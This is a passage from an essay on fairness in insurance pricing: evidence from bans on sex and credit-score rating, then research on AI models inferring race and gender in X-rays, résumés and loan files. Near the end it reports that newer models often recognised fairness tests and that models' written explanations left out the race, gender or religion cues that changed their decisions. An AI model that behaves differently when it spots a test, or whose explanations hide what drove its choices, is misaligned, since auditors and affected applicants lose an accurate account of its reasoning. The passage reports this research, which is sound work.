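The obvious objection to deciding case by case is that a long enough list of criteria can justify any result. Someone who wants insurers to use genetic tests can stress that the results are predictive and that people with high-risk results buy more insurance. Someone who wants a ban can stress that nobody chooses their genes and that people may avoid useful tests. Both apply the criteria correctly. The four countries above had much the same arguments available and adopted four different rules.

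In *Towards a Universal Framework*, Avraham and colleagues call the usual contrast between efficiency and fairness "too generic" to explain or predict state law, because both sides can always find arguments of each kind. They propose a simpler model based on three factors: how well a feature predicts claims, how much adverse selection a ban would cause, and how far society regards using the feature as illicit. They argue that these factors explain much of the variation between features and between kinds of insurance.

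That reply has two weaknesses. First, the researchers fitted the model to the same laws that had contradicted some of their earlier predictions, so it needs testing on laws passed since 2012. Second, the model explains what legislatures do, and legislatures can be wrong. If a state allows a feature because insurers fear adverse selection, it still has to ask whether that fear is justified. Avraham and colleagues report that the danger of adverse selection varies greatly between markets and is often smaller than economists assumed.

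A better reply is that the criteria sometimes agree. Using race to price life insurance fails nearly all of them, because people do not choose their race, the practice deepens an old disadvantage, and the customer gains nothing from the higher price. Using a patient's sex when checking for ovarian cancer meets most of them. Any reasonable weighting of the criteria would therefore lead to rejecting the first use and allowing the second.

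When the criteria conflict, applying them in a set order can partly replace assigning them weights. The Canadian test puts the search for an alternative before any balancing, so an insurer that could practically measure the behaviour cannot defend using the group average by pointing to its accuracy. Cystatin C is the corresponding alternative in the kidney case. This ordering narrows the disagreement, but a judge still has to decide how much expense or loss of privacy makes an alternative impractical.

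The remaining choices need explicit weights. Boonen and colleagues show how this could work for prices. Their program searches for pricing rules that do well on accuracy and three kinds of fairness, and keeps those that cannot improve on one measure without doing worse on another. A second step picks the rule closest to an imagined ideal. People must still decide how much accuracy a given gain in fairness is worth, but the method requires them to state their weights, so others can check how the price would change under different ones.

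A legislature can also give reasons that later evidence could contradict. Australia's ban rests largely on the claim that fear of insurers stops people from taking genetic tests, and the law requires a review after five years. By then the government should be able to see whether more people are taking the tests and whether life insurance has become more expensive. If testing has not increased, supporters of the ban will need a different argument.

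## What bans on rating factors did to prices and demand

Supporters of a ban on a rating factor usually expect it to move money from one group of customers to another, while insurers often warn that it will raise prices generally or drive customers away. Much of the evidence comes from forecasts and simulations. Economists have studied the actual effects of only a few bans, mainly the EU's ban on pricing by sex, which applied to insurers from 21 December 2012, and a short ban on credit scores in Washington State.

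### Forecasts for British drivers and pensioners

Oxera's 2010 study for the Association of British Insurers forecast how car insurance premiums would change if insurers stopped using sex as a factor. The actuarial consultants EMB calculated premiums with and without it, using policy and claims cost data for 2008 from major insurers. Without it, the calculated premiums rose by almost 25% on average for women under 25 and fell by 10% for men under 25. Oxera also expected that using the same annuity rate for men and women would cut payments to men, who were most of the buyers, by 2% or more.

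Oxera also predicted that insurers might hold more capital, restrict cover, aim their advertising at the sex that was cheaper to insure, or add a margin to their prices because they were less certain of their costs. It said young women might put off buying a car and young men might buy more powerful ones.

The Institute and Faculty of Actuaries (2011) published another forecast on the day of the *Test-Achats* ruling. Duncan Anderson, a motor insurance actuary, expected premiums for women aged 17 to 20 to rise by around 40%. Men of that age were paying £2,976 on average and women £1,694, and the midpoint is 38% above the women's price. His colleague Dave Grimshaw expected little change in life insurance prices. A non-smoking 30-year-old man paid about £8 a month for £150,000 of cover and a similar woman £6 to £7, so a common price would add at most a pound or so to her monthly premium.

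### British quotes after the ban

Insurers began changing their prices before the deadline. Insurance Age's *Young women drivers impacted by EU gender directive* (2013) reports that average quotes for women aged 17 to 20 rose by 16.4% between September and December 2012, while quotes for men of the same age fell by 10.7%. Actuarial Post's *Young female drivers hardest hit by EU Gender Directive* (2013) reports that in the first three months of 2013 the women's quotes rose by another 13.6% and the men's fell by another 3.8%. Both articles use an index compiled by the price-comparison site Confused.com and the consultancy Towers Watson.

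Over the whole year to early 2013, the young women's quotes rose by 20.7% and the young men's fell by 21.6%. The average quote for all drivers fell by 9.8%. Relative to that average, young women's quotes rose by about 34% and young men's fell by about 13%. Oxera had forecast somewhat smaller changes, but its forecasts covered everyone under 25, and sex matters less at 24 than at 18. The forecasts were therefore about right on who would pay more and by how much.

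Some figures from the time were more dramatic. Uswitch (2013), another comparison site, announced a month after the ban that women aged 17 and 18 were paying 50% more. Across all ages, using figures for over 20,000 drivers, it put the increase for women at 8% and the fall for men at 6%. Comparison sites earn money when people shop around, so they had a reason to publicise the largest rise they could find.

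Oxera's warning that insurers would add a margin for uncertainty is harder to check. Average quotes fell, so any margin was smaller than whatever was pushing prices down. One likely cause of the fall was an April 2013 change in the law on injury claims, which aimed to reduce legal costs and fraud.

Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen (2014) make a more controlled comparison in *Surprising Selection Effects in the UK Car Insurance Market*. They requested quotes for the same invented drivers in June 2012 and June 2013, keeping the car, mileage and other details constant. The table shows the average quotes for comprehensive insurance, which also covers damage to the driver's own car.

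| Age | Man, 2012 | Woman, 2012 | Either sex, 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 23 | £1,533 | £1,142 | £1,122 |
| 44 | £453 | £425 | £375 |

The ban may have raised the 23-year-old woman's price even though her quote hardly changed. Quotes for 44-year-olds, which were nearly the same for men and women before the ban, fell by about 15%. If the 23-year-olds' quotes had fallen as much, the woman would have paid about £975 and the man about £1,310. By this estimate, the ban raised her price by 15% and lowered his by 14%. The estimate assumes that other changes in the market affected both ages equally, which may be wrong because the reform of injury claims could have mattered more for young drivers.

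### Larger deductibles for small savings

Cannon and his co-authors also looked at deductibles, the part of each claim that customers pay themselves. Accepting a larger deductible normally lowers the premium. Among the cheapest quarter of quotes for 23-year-old solicitors in 2012, a man had to add £17 to his deductible to save £10 on the premium, and a woman had to add £13. In 2013 both had to add £44 for the same saving.

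Rothschild and Stiglitz's model predicts a change of this kind, because insurers that can no longer separate young drivers by sex have more reason to separate them by the cover they choose. If insurers did this, the ban harmed low-risk drivers partly by weakening their cover, which an index of average premiums would not measure.

The effect was clear only among the cheapest quotes. The change across all insurers was small and not statistically significant, as was the change for 44-year-olds. Other results from the same data cast doubt on whether insurers were following the theory closely. Third-party insurance, which covers only harm to other people, cost more than comprehensive insurance from the same company, about £1,080 more for a 23-year-old male solicitor in 2012.

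Cannon and colleagues suspect that cautious drivers buy comprehensive cover, while riskier ones assume third-party cover must be cheaper and never check. If so, the riskiest customers were buying the least insurance, the opposite of what the standard theory predicts. *More for less?* (Cannon, Cipriani and Bazar-Rosen, 2016) found that the anomaly was still present in 2015, after the ban, though slightly smaller.

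### Why the gap between men and women widened again

Recent averages seem to show that the ban has failed. According to Confused.com's *Car insurance for women*, men paid £772 on average in spring 2026 and women £631, a difference of £141. The difference was only £27 in the first half of 2013.

The £27 gap dates from after the ban. In early 2011, before the ban, the averages on the same index were £728 for men and £655 for women, a difference of £73. The gap narrowed when the ban took effect and has since grown to almost twice its early 2011 size. Men paid 11% more than women in early 2011 and 22% more in 2026.

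The size of the gap before the ban also depends on the website. Uswitch put it at 14% just before the ban, while Claims Journal (2012) reported figures from MoneySupermarket, a third comparison site, that imply 26%. Different sites attract different drivers, so a figure from one site before the ban should not be compared with a figure from another site after it.

Confused.com's averages look different for drivers aged 17 to 20, whose prices depended most on sex. The table's second row comes from Insurance Age's *Average car insurance price difference between sexes just £27* (2013).

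| Period | Men aged 17–20 | Women aged 17–20 | Men's price above women's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2011 | £2,976 | £1,694 | 76% |
| April–June 2012 | £3,596 | £1,878 | 91% |
| April–June 2013 | £2,493 | £1,995 | 25% |
| March–May 2026 | £2,076 | £1,416 | 47% |

Among these drivers, the gap has also grown since 2013 but remains well below its level before the ban.

One explanation is that insurers have found proxies for sex, but the gap between men's and women's average premiums can also widen without any proxy. Suppose an insurer charges 1,000 for a powerful car and 500 for any other, and each price matches the claims of both the men and the women who drive that type of car. If 40% of men and 20% of women have powerful cars, men pay 700 on average and women 600. If repairs to powerful cars then become more expensive and their premium rises to 1,500, the averages become 900 and 700, so the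 gap doubles without the insurer inferring anyone's sex.

Real drivers differ in many such ways. Confused.com says that men tend to drive more powerful and expensive cars and have more convictions. Greg Wilson, who runs the comparison site Quotezone, says in Which?'s *Mr, Mrs, Miss or Ms* that men's higher quotes could reflect their occupations, mileage and claims. Each of these could be a proxy for sex, a legitimate factor or both, and we can't tell which from average premiums.

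### Occupation as a possible proxy

A better test would be to check whether the effect of one permitted factor, such as occupation, on price changed when insurers could no longer use sex as a factor. If quotes rose for young drivers in mostly male jobs and fell for those in mostly female jobs, occupation had probably become a proxy for sex. That would not prove that an insurer meant to get round the ban, because deleting sex from a pricing model can by itself produce the same shift.

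The credit-rating agency Fitch argued in Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* that occupation is not a proxy for sex, because a person's job is informative about their driving habits and lifestyle. In a 2011 survey of quotes, harbour pilots were quoted less than nurses, although most pilots are men, and owners of mobile discos, who drive late at night, were quoted the most. This is good evidence that occupation predicts claims in its own right. But the survey was done before the ban, when insurers could still ask for a driver's sex and had no need to infer it, so it cannot show whether occupation became a proxy afterwards.

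Later studies suggest that insurers at least stopped using sex directly. For *Pricing risk*, Byrne collected nearly 40,000 quotes from ten Irish insurers and found no difference between the quotes for men and women whose details were otherwise identical. Location was the third most important factor, after age and claims record, and quotes were higher in places with more crime, deprivation and ethnic diversity. Having made a claim also raised quotes more in places where they were already high.

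*Testing software for non-discrimination* (2025) found no systematic advantage for either sex in Italy, but a driver's birthplace still affected the price. Drivers born in Naples systematically received higher quotes, and the price difference between drivers born in Italy and those born in Morocco or China was even larger. Riskier drivers also received fewer quotes. A ban that covers only prices lets insurers discourage customers this way, much as the nineteenth-century American bans on race-based rates did.

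### Credit scores in American home insurance

American insurers also price by credit history. In 1993 FICO, the company behind the best-known credit score for lenders, introduced a version for insurers, and by 2005 it was widely used. These credit-based insurance scores rely on people's records of borrowing and repayment and are very similar to ordinary credit scores. California, Massachusetts and Maryland banned them from home insurance pricing in the early 2000s because of concerns about unfair discrimination.

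In *Pricing Protection*, Blonz, Hossain and colleagues (2026) measured how much credit scores matter in home insurance pricing. They linked 70 million policies from 2015 to 2024 to the owners' mortgages and to estimates of each property's disaster risk. In 2024, the fifth of owners with the lowest credit scores paid about $550 a year more than the fifth with the highest for the same cover and deductible, a gap equal to about 24% of the average premium. Disaster risk did not explain the gap, which grew slightly after they adjusted for it.

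A low credit score therefore raises both mortgage interest and insurance premiums for homeowners. In 2024, an owner with a score of 620 paid about 0.4% of the mortgage balance more in interest per year than an owner with a score of 800, and about the same amount more in insurance premiums.

It isn't obvious why a record of late payments should predict damage to a house. Blonz and colleagues divide an owner's expected claims into three parts:

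expected claims = chance of damage × cost of the damage × chance that the owner files a claim.

If two houses each have a 5% chance of 10,000 in damage, and one owner would file a claim for it 80% of the time and the other 60%, their expected claims are 400 and 300. An owner with savings may pay for a small repair to avoid a higher premium later, while one who has no savings and cannot borrow cheaply may have to claim.

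Several of their results support this explanation. Areas with lower average scores have more frequent but smaller claims, and higher total losses relative to the amount insured. By 2024, insurers charged owners with very low scores about $1.10 for each dollar of expected disaster damage and owners with very high scores about $0.90. Poor maintenance seems less important, because the gap was nearly as large, relative to premiums, in houses less than 15 years old. The gap was also no larger in states where insurers spend more on contesting claims, as it might be if people with low scores filed more dubious claims. The researchers call these tests suggestive because they had no claims data for individual owners.

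### Washington's temporary ban

In the three states with long-standing bans, the price gap between people with the lowest and highest scores was about $170 a year over the whole period, compared with about $380 elsewhere. But those states also differ in other ways in how they regulate insurance. Washington State offers a cleaner test because its rule changed suddenly and then changed back.

In March 2021 the state's insurance commissioner issued an emergency rule that barred insurers from using credit information for car, home and renters' insurance. He argued that the pandemic had made credit histories unreliable, partly because federal law let many borrowers postpone mortgage payments. The rule took effect in June. Insurers could replace the credit factor with a neutral one that kept their total premiums constant, or revise their rates more thoroughly without using credit.

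Insurers challenged the rule, and in October 2021 a court overturned it because the commissioner had not justified issuing it as an emergency measure. He adopted it again through the normal procedure in February 2022, but legal proceedings kept it from taking effect, and a court struck it down in August. The ban was therefore fully in force for only about four months. In the uncertain months that followed, some insurers returned to credit scores and others kept their neutral factors.

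Most policies renew once a year, so an owner who renewed in May 2021 kept a price based on credit, while a similar owner who renewed in July got a price set without it. Blonz and colleagues used this difference in timing to study the ban. They compared each owner's premiums over time, so lasting differences between owners, such as the state of the house or a discount for buying two policies from one company, could not affect the result. Before the ban, premiums for owners with different credit scores moved in parallel.

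After the ban took effect, annual premiums for the lowest-scoring fifth of owners fell by about $175 relative to middle-scoring owners, and premiums for the highest-scoring fifth rose by about $100. Among policies that renewed in October 2021, the gap between low and high scores was about 70% smaller than before the ban. By September 2022, after the final ruling, the gap had returned to its previous size.

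This is the best available evidence that a ban can move money between customers. Insurers could put more weight on other factors that correlate with credit, but they did not rebuild most of the gap in the time they had. The gap in Washington during the ban was about the same size as in the three states where insurers have had two decades to adapt, which suggests that more time would not have made much difference. The remaining 30% of the gap could come from these other factors, including past claims, or from insurers that had not yet changed their prices.

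The researchers found no effect on how much cover people bought, their deductibles or missed mortgage payments. This is limited evidence that bans leave demand unchanged, because everyone in the data had a mortgage and lenders usually require insurance, so few of these owners could have dropped it. People also tend to keep the policy they have, and four months gave them little time to reconsider.

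Blonz and colleagues add an argument about incentives that favours a ban. An owner who borrows money to strengthen a roof reduces the risk of damage, but the premium could rise if the debt lowers the owner's credit score.

### Whether credit scores stand in for race

Insurers do not use race, and Blonz and colleagues did not study it. Critics of credit scores see them as a proxy for race because Black and Hispanic Americans have lower scores on average. The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed this difference in a 2007 study of car insurance. It also found that scores predicted claims within each racial group, and that little of their effect came from acting as a proxy for race. Critics objected that the Commission had relied on data that insurers supplied voluntarily.

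Part of the dispute is about what counts as a proxy. If scores predict claims equally well for white and Black customers, the discrimination-free price keeps nearly all of the surcharge for a low score, and Black customers would still pay more on average. Someone who judges insurers by average results would object, and so would someone who accepts Hellman's argument about compounding injustice, if past discrimination helps explain why Black families have less savings.

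The evidence that owners with low credit scores claim more because they are short of cash strengthens that second objection. It suggests that the score measures how well an owner can absorb a loss rather than how carefully they look after the house. An insurer can reply that the claims cost it the same either way. That is true, but Prudential could have defended its mortality tables with the same argument.

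*Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* reports that car insurance in Illinois cost $34 to $158 a year more in minority zip codes than in white zip codes with comparable risk. These figures compare areas rather than individuals and do not isolate the effect of credit scores. A study that linked race, credit and claims for individual homeowners could settle the factual part of the dispute.

### Annuities that undo half the transfer

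Insurers can also respond to a ban by changing what they sell. Finkelstein, Poterba and Rothschild (2009), in *Redistribution by insurance market regulation*, simulated this for the British annuity market, where people then had to turn their pension savings into an annuity but could choose what kind. Because women live longer, a ban on pricing by sex should move money from men to women.

New contracts could reduce that transfer. Suppose an insurer that may not consider sex offers two annuities, one that pays the same amount every year and one that pays more in the early years and less later. People who expect to die fairly young prefer the second, and more of them are men than women. Its buyers therefore cost less than average over their lifetimes, so competition leads insurers to offer it on better terms. Men recover part of what they lost under the ban, without insurers having to ask about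 sex.

Finkelstein and colleagues found that such changes to contracts could undo up to half of the transfer that would occur if everyone had to buy one fixed contract, as in a state pension. At the annuity prices Oxera reported for 2010, a common rate that cut a man's £6,510 a year by 2% would pay about £6,380. A woman who had been getting £6,111 would gain about £270 a year, or about £135 if new contracts undid half of the transfer.

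These results come from a model fitted to British data, not from watching insurers respond to a ban. They depend on how well people can predict their own lifespans and how skilfully insurers design contracts. British car insurers, who charged more for less cover, were less skilful than the theory assumes. Oxera also suggested that men might stop buying annuities if the government went ahead with plans to end compulsory purchase. Britain has since ended compulsory purchase, which would make the effect of the sex ban hard to isolate.

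### German annuity buyers

In *On the Demand Effects of Rate Regulation*, Jaspersen, Richter and Soika (2015) studied 18,764 annuity contracts that a large European life insurer sold in Germany between 2011 and 2014. Under these contracts, customers pay into an investment fund for many years and then receive an income for life.

Customers made two choices that depended on how long they expected to live. The first was whether to hold 30%, 50% or 70% of the fund in shares. The insurer guaranteed a minimum income if the fund did badly. This guarantee is worth more when the fund is riskier and when the customer will draw the income for longer, so women had paid a higher fee for it. The second choice was a period of up to 30 years during which payments would continue even if the customer died. This is worth more to someone who may die early, so men had paid a higher fee for it.

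The ban made one option cheaper and the other dearer for each sex. Theory predicts that customers would choose more of whatever became cheaper.

| Customer and choice | Fee after the ban | Predicted change | Observed change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, share of the fund in shares | Lower | Higher | Lower |
| Men, share of the fund in shares | Higher | Lower | Lower |
| Women, guaranteed payment period | Higher | Shorter | Shorter |
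| Men, guaranteed payment period | Lower | Longer | Shorter |

Both sexes chose safer funds and shorter periods. Two of the four predictions came true, but prices cannot explain why men and women moved in the same direction both times. A general change in the stock market or in people's attitudes could. To rule this out, Jaspersen and colleagues compared these customers with buyers of Riester pensions, which are state-subsidised and for which insurers had charged both sexes the same prices since 2006. Riester buyers did not change in the same way.

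The researchers suggest that public discussion of the ban made the new contracts look like poor value to everyone, but they had no data to test this. Riester buyers may also have been a poor comparison, since the subsidy attracts a different kind of customer. The data include only people who bought a contract, so they omit men who decided against an annuity because of the new price.

Research on Japanese car insurance also provides little evidence that customers respond to regulated prices as theory predicts. Jaspersen and colleagues cite a 2006 study by Saito, who found that high-risk and low-risk drivers bought the same cover, although regulation limited how much insurers could vary prices between them. The rules did not change during the study, so it cannot show what a ban would do.

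### Germans who changed health insurer

Customers responded more as expected in German health insurance. Most Germans belong to public insurers, but some, including civil servants and many of the self-employed, can choose private cover. Unlike public insurers, private insurers had charged women more because their medical costs are higher on average. The ban therefore made private cover more attractive to women and less so to men.

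Huang and Salm used a large household survey to follow people who switched between public and private insurance. In *The Effect of a Ban on Gender-Based Pricing on Risk Selection* (2018), they found that after the ban, women became more likely, relative to men, to switch from public to private insurance. The effect was strongest among the self-employed and people in low-paid part-time jobs known as mini-jobs. Civil servants did not react, because employer subsidies had always made private insurance the better deal for them. The ban did not affect the difference between the sexes in switching back to public insurance.

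The estimate is a difference between women and men, so it could mean that more women joined private insurers, fewer men did, or both. In each case, private insurers ended up with a more expensive group of customers and public insurers with a cheaper one. Private insurers had previously attracted people with lower costs, so here the ban reduced an existing imbalance. A study of private insurers alone would have found adverse selection and missed the benefit to the public system.

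### When healthy people could go without insurance

In the early 1990s, when Americans could choose to go without health insurance, several states required insurers to charge healthy and sick people the same premium. In *Regulatory Redistribution in the Market for Health Insurance*, Clemens (2014) found that the share of people with private coverage fell by 8 to 11 percentage points more in those states than in comparable markets. Coverage had recovered most of this loss by the early 2000s. The recovery was strongest where states had extended public insurance to more adults in poor health.

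Public insurance could bring healthy people back by covering some of the sick. In an invented example, 90 healthy people cost 2,000 a year each and ten sick people cost 20,000 each, so a common price has to be 3,800 to cover costs. If a public programme takes over five of the sick, the price for everyone else falls to about 2,950. Healthy people still pay more than they cost, but more of them may now think the policy is worth having.

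This is the clearest evidence of buyers leaving after a ban, but it concerns health, which is a much stronger predictor than sex and can multiply a person's expected costs many times. Sex changed the price of Grimshaw's life insurance by a pound or two a month, which is unlikely to make anyone cancel.

### Conditions for a lasting transfer

Whether customers can leave explains much of the difference between these cases. British drivers must have insurance, and American mortgage lenders usually require it. In both markets, prices for different groups moved closer together when the ban took effect, and no study found a wave of cancellations. Some customers left when they could choose another system, as in Germany, or go without insurance, as in the United States. A legislature that bans a strong predictor in a voluntary market therefore needs a way to keep low-risk customers, such as a subsidy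 or a public programme for the most expensive cases.

Even when cover is compulsory, insurers can undo part of a transfer because customers can choose between contracts. In a model by Finkelstein and colleagues, insurers could undo up to half of it. Insurers have most room to respond when a permitted factor is closely linked to the banned one, as engine power was to sex among young German drivers, or when they can vary deductibles and payment schedules. They had less success replacing credit scores, perhaps because no other factor gives the same information about an owner's finances. A rule that fixes the contract as well as the price would protect the transfer better, but it would stop customers from choosing the cover that suits them.

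The evidence is thin. It comes from a handful of markets, and much of the British data consists of quotes, which do not show who bought a policy. None of these studies counts a young woman who gave up driving in 2013 because of the price. Insurers and comparison sites hold records of people who asked for a price but bought nothing. If regulators collected those records before and after a ban, they could measure how many customers it drove away.

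## Whether AI models can ignore a group they are able to infer

An insurer that wants to stop using sex can at least find the column that records it. A model that reads job applications, loan files or medical scans may have no such column, but many small details can still indicate a person's group. Suppose ten details in a résumé, such as a sport or a turn of phrase, are each 1.5 times as common among women as among men, and are otherwise unrelated. One of these details raises the probability that the applicant is a woman from 50% to 60%. All ten raise it to 98%, and if the employer deletes one, the other nine still raise it to 97%.

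A model can learn such a pattern without anyone intending it if the pattern helps with its training task. The discrimination-free price removes the influence of proxies from a list of permitted features, but nobody can draw up such a list for every phrase in a letter or every pixel in an image.

### Race in chest X-rays

In the best-known demonstration, *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from scans, a task radiologists had thought almost impossible. They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a model gives a higher score to a random member of a group than to a random non-member. The AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect prediction. For chest X-rays, it was between 0.91 and 0.99, even at hospitals whose images were not used in training.

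The researchers then looked for a feature that explained how the models inferred race, and could not find one. Body-mass index alone predicted race with an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Removing bone-density information from the images made little difference. In most cases, a ninth of the image was almost as informative as the whole, so a hospital could not hide a patient's race by blacking out one part.

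These networks were trained to predict race, however, and race may be of little use to a network trained to diagnose disease. In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) tested this by training a network to diagnose chest diseases, freezing it, and then training a small add-on to predict race from the network's internal calculations. The add-on's AUC was 0.64, better than guessing but far below the 2022 figures. They also describe work by Ben Glocker and colleagues, who found about as much racial information in diagnostic networks as in a network trained on ordinary photographs. Earlier research had found that X-ray models missed more disease in Black patients, but this gap tended to disappear once researchers adjusted for age, sex and the mix of diseases.

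Some diagnostic models do seem to use race. *Detecting Shortcut Learning for Fair Medical AI using Shortcut Testing*, a 2022 study, produced more than 120 versions of a network that detects enlarged hearts. The more strongly a version encoded race, the more its error rates tended to differ between Black and white patients. The type of scan matters too. In *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging*, networks could predict age and sex from ultrasound videos of the heart. They predicted race less accurately, apparently through other known differences between the patient groups, and did worse at other hospitals.

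### Clues in an anonymous résumé

Large language models infer groups from much more ordinary evidence. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote 620 versions of 20 Australian résumés. Versions of the same résumé differed only in a closing section about community work, activities and interests, and all listed English as the only language. Nine open-weight models identified the intended ethnic background in 76% of cases. They were always right when the clues were explicit, but when the clues were faint, accuracy ranged from 9% to 69% depending on the model.

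The models' hiring scores hardly changed, though. Any common difference between minority applicants and otherwise identical Anglo applicants was below 0.13 points on a scale of 100. By contrast, *Small Changes, Big Impact* (Tan, Khoo and colleagues, 2026), a similar test with 4,100 anonymised résumés in Singapore, found that models inferred ethnicity from languages and gender from hobbies and activities, and favoured résumés with details typical of Chinese and Caucasian men. A model's ability to infer a group therefore doesn't establish whether the group changes its decisions.

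*Fairness Beyond Anonymization?* (2026) examined German résumés written by language models, with personal details removed and the wording made gender-neutral. Gender was still easy to recover, mainly from a few word choices such as *Fachkraft*, a neutral term for a skilled worker, but ethnicity was hard to recover.

### The same application with another name

Researchers usually test whether an applicant's group changes a model's decision by giving the model two copies of one application with only the name changed. Economists have long tested employers the same way, with pairs of fictitious résumés. Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran this test on 14 models, asking each to accept or reject candidates in 24,024 pairs for real American job postings. GPT-3.5, released in 2023, called back candidates with typically white names 2.12 percentage points more often than those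 with typically Black names, slightly more than the 1.6-point gap in a large field experiment with American employers. Every later model either showed no significant gap or favoured Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-3.5 favoured men, but most later models favoured women, by up to 5.80 points.

Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, changed the names on real résumés and told models such as GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash not to discriminate. With a bare prompt, the models treated racial and gender groups almost equally. The researchers then made the task more realistic by adding a company's name, location and description of its culture, and in some tests an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates. Gaps in interview rates rose to as much as 12 percentage points, always in favour of Black and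 female candidates. The gaps stayed about the same size when the researchers deleted the company's statements about diversity, so those statements were not the cause.

*Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026) reports a partial replication that used the same résumés with seven models. Each model showed at least one effect of race or gender, again in favour of Black or female candidates. Most of the effects were between three and five points.

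Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less in five newer models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They made 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, and none of their 36 planned comparisons showed a significant gap after they corrected for the number of tests. In hiring, they also ruled out a penalty of more than about a twentieth of a place in a ranking of four candidates. Being listed first improved a candidate's rank by about a tenth of a place, at least as much as any effect of race or gender.

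This does not refute Karvonen and Marks, because Vohra and Ravikiran used short prompts without company descriptions, and the earlier models had also looked fair with such prompts. The newer models also often recognised the tests. When asked the purpose of a request that showed one application under four names, they called it a fairness test 89% of the time. They rarely did so when the candidates' qualifications also varied, and those comparisons showed no significant gap either.

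Tests on loans give mixed results. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (Tripathy and Buckmann, 2026), Google's Gemma 3 was given 1,500 pairs of invented mortgage applications and approved 27.27% of those with white names and 27.13% of those with Black names. Arcuschin and colleagues found that adding a sentence about the applicant's religion affected loan decisions, with Claude Sonnet 4 approving applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. *MortarBench* (2026) asked models which deposits in a mortgage file might have come from abroad, and they picked deposits linked to non-English names in 74% of cases. A lender that relied on these answers could ask some applicants for more paperwork because of their names.

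There is less evidence on insurance. *Semantic insurance pricing with large language models* (2026) describes a system in which a language model converts a written description of each policy into numbers for a pricing model. The researchers added words about race to 100,000 descriptions to see whether the price changed. They present this as a test of sensitivity, not of fairness to real customers, and warn that a system that can use any new information can also use information that should not affect the price. They recommend fixed templates that omit protected features.

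All these results depend on how the test signals the group. *AgentFairBench* (2026) notes that names associated with a race also suggest social class, and that no test based on names can fully separate the two. *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026) cites a study of 14.8 million prompts in which the size and even the direction of the measured bias changed with the cue used to signal the group. A gap in favour of Black applicants is also a failure to ignore race, so the reversal since 2023 does not show that models have learned to ignore it.

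### What the explanations leave out

An employer cannot rely on a model's explanations to reveal whether race influenced its decisions. Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning of models that had shown significant gaps and found no reference to race or gender. They also examined 63 résumés on which Claude 4 Sonnet's decision had changed with the name, and again found no reference to either.

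In an example from Arcuschin and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 assessed two loan applications that had identical finances and differed only in a sentence about religion. It rejected one, saying the applicant's debts were too high for his income, and approved the other, saying his good credit record outweighed the same debts. Across all the loan decisions that changed with religion, only 12.4% of the explanations cited it.

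Models sometimes mention the group in their explanations. Arcuschin and colleagues excluded many other effects because the explanations mentioned the feature, even if only to call it irrelevant. But an explanation that leaves out race is not evidence that race had no effect. Asking for an explanation may even do harm, since Tan and colleagues found that it could increase the gaps between groups.

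### Deleting names and rewriting text

The simplest remedy is to delete names and other personal details. This removes the most obvious clue, but many others can remain, as they did in the Australian, Singaporean and German résumés. Karvonen and Marks added one line to anonymous résumés, naming an alumni group at either a historically Black college or a mainly white one. The models favoured the candidates from the historically Black colleges. An employer could delete colleges too, but would lose information it may legitimately want.

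A more thorough approach is to rewrite the whole text. *Same Facts, Different Remedy* (Priest, 2026) studied models that decide whether a customer who complains about a bank should get money. Priest had each complaint rewritten in styles typical of different ages, education levels and social classes, with instructions to keep the facts the same. Better-educated and higher-class styles did slightly better, though no gap in the payment rate exceeded half a percentage point. Putting every complaint into one plain style before the decision cut GPT-4o-mini's education gap by 94% and its class gap by 87%. The same rewriting reversed two gaps in another model, so a firm would need to test the method on its own system.

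Cropping is the equivalent for images. Sutariya and Petersen compared three versions of the same X-rays at a hospital that had supplied no training data:

| Image | AUC for race | AUC for diagnosis |
|---|---|---|
| Whole X-ray | 0.623 | 0.742 |
| Cropped to a box around the lungs | 0.593 | 0.738 |
| Everything outside the lungs and their margins blacked out | 0.566 | 0.696 |

Cropping removed some of the racial information with little harm to diagnosis, while blacking out the surroundings removed more but made diagnosis worse. Neither changed the AUC for predicting race much at the hospital that supplied the training data.

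### Telling a model to ignore the group

Telling a model not to discriminate is easy and leaves the application intact. Karvonen and Marks tried four instructions, from a brief reminder of the law to a detailed statement of fair hiring principles, and all four worked in the simple setting. But when they added details about a company, the gap between groups for one model, Mistral Small, rose from 2 to 11 points under the same instructions.

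Other changes to the prompt had unpredictable effects. Asking GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini to reason before deciding removed a racial gap of six to nine points, but the gap returned when the researchers asked the models for only the top 10% of candidates. An employer that tests an instruction with one prompt therefore can't assume it will work with another.

### Training against inference

Developers can instead train a model so that its internal calculations contain less information about the group. The study of enlarged hearts did this by giving the network a second task, predicting race. An adjustable setting made the shared part of the network more or less useful for that prediction. Some versions had more equal error rates than the original and were just as accurate at finding enlarged hearts.

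This requires records of race for the training images, and the result covers one condition in one dataset. Reducing one kind of bias can also make others worse. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) found this after examining several methods, including one that changes a small part of a language model so that it assigns equal probability to stereotypes and their opposites.

### Editing the direction that represents the group

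A language model represents each word as a long list of numbers, which it revises in a series of steps called layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged these numbers over texts about Black people and over otherwise similar texts about white people. The difference between the two averages gives a direction that represents race inside the model. If v is the model's list of numbers at some point, u is that direction with its length set to one, and b is the midpoint between the two groups, the edit replaces v with

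v′ = v − (v · u − b) u.

Suppose the average position along this direction is 6 for one group and 2 for the other. The edit moves every applicant to 4 and leaves everything else unchanged. Karvonen and Marks applied it for race and gender, at every word and layer.

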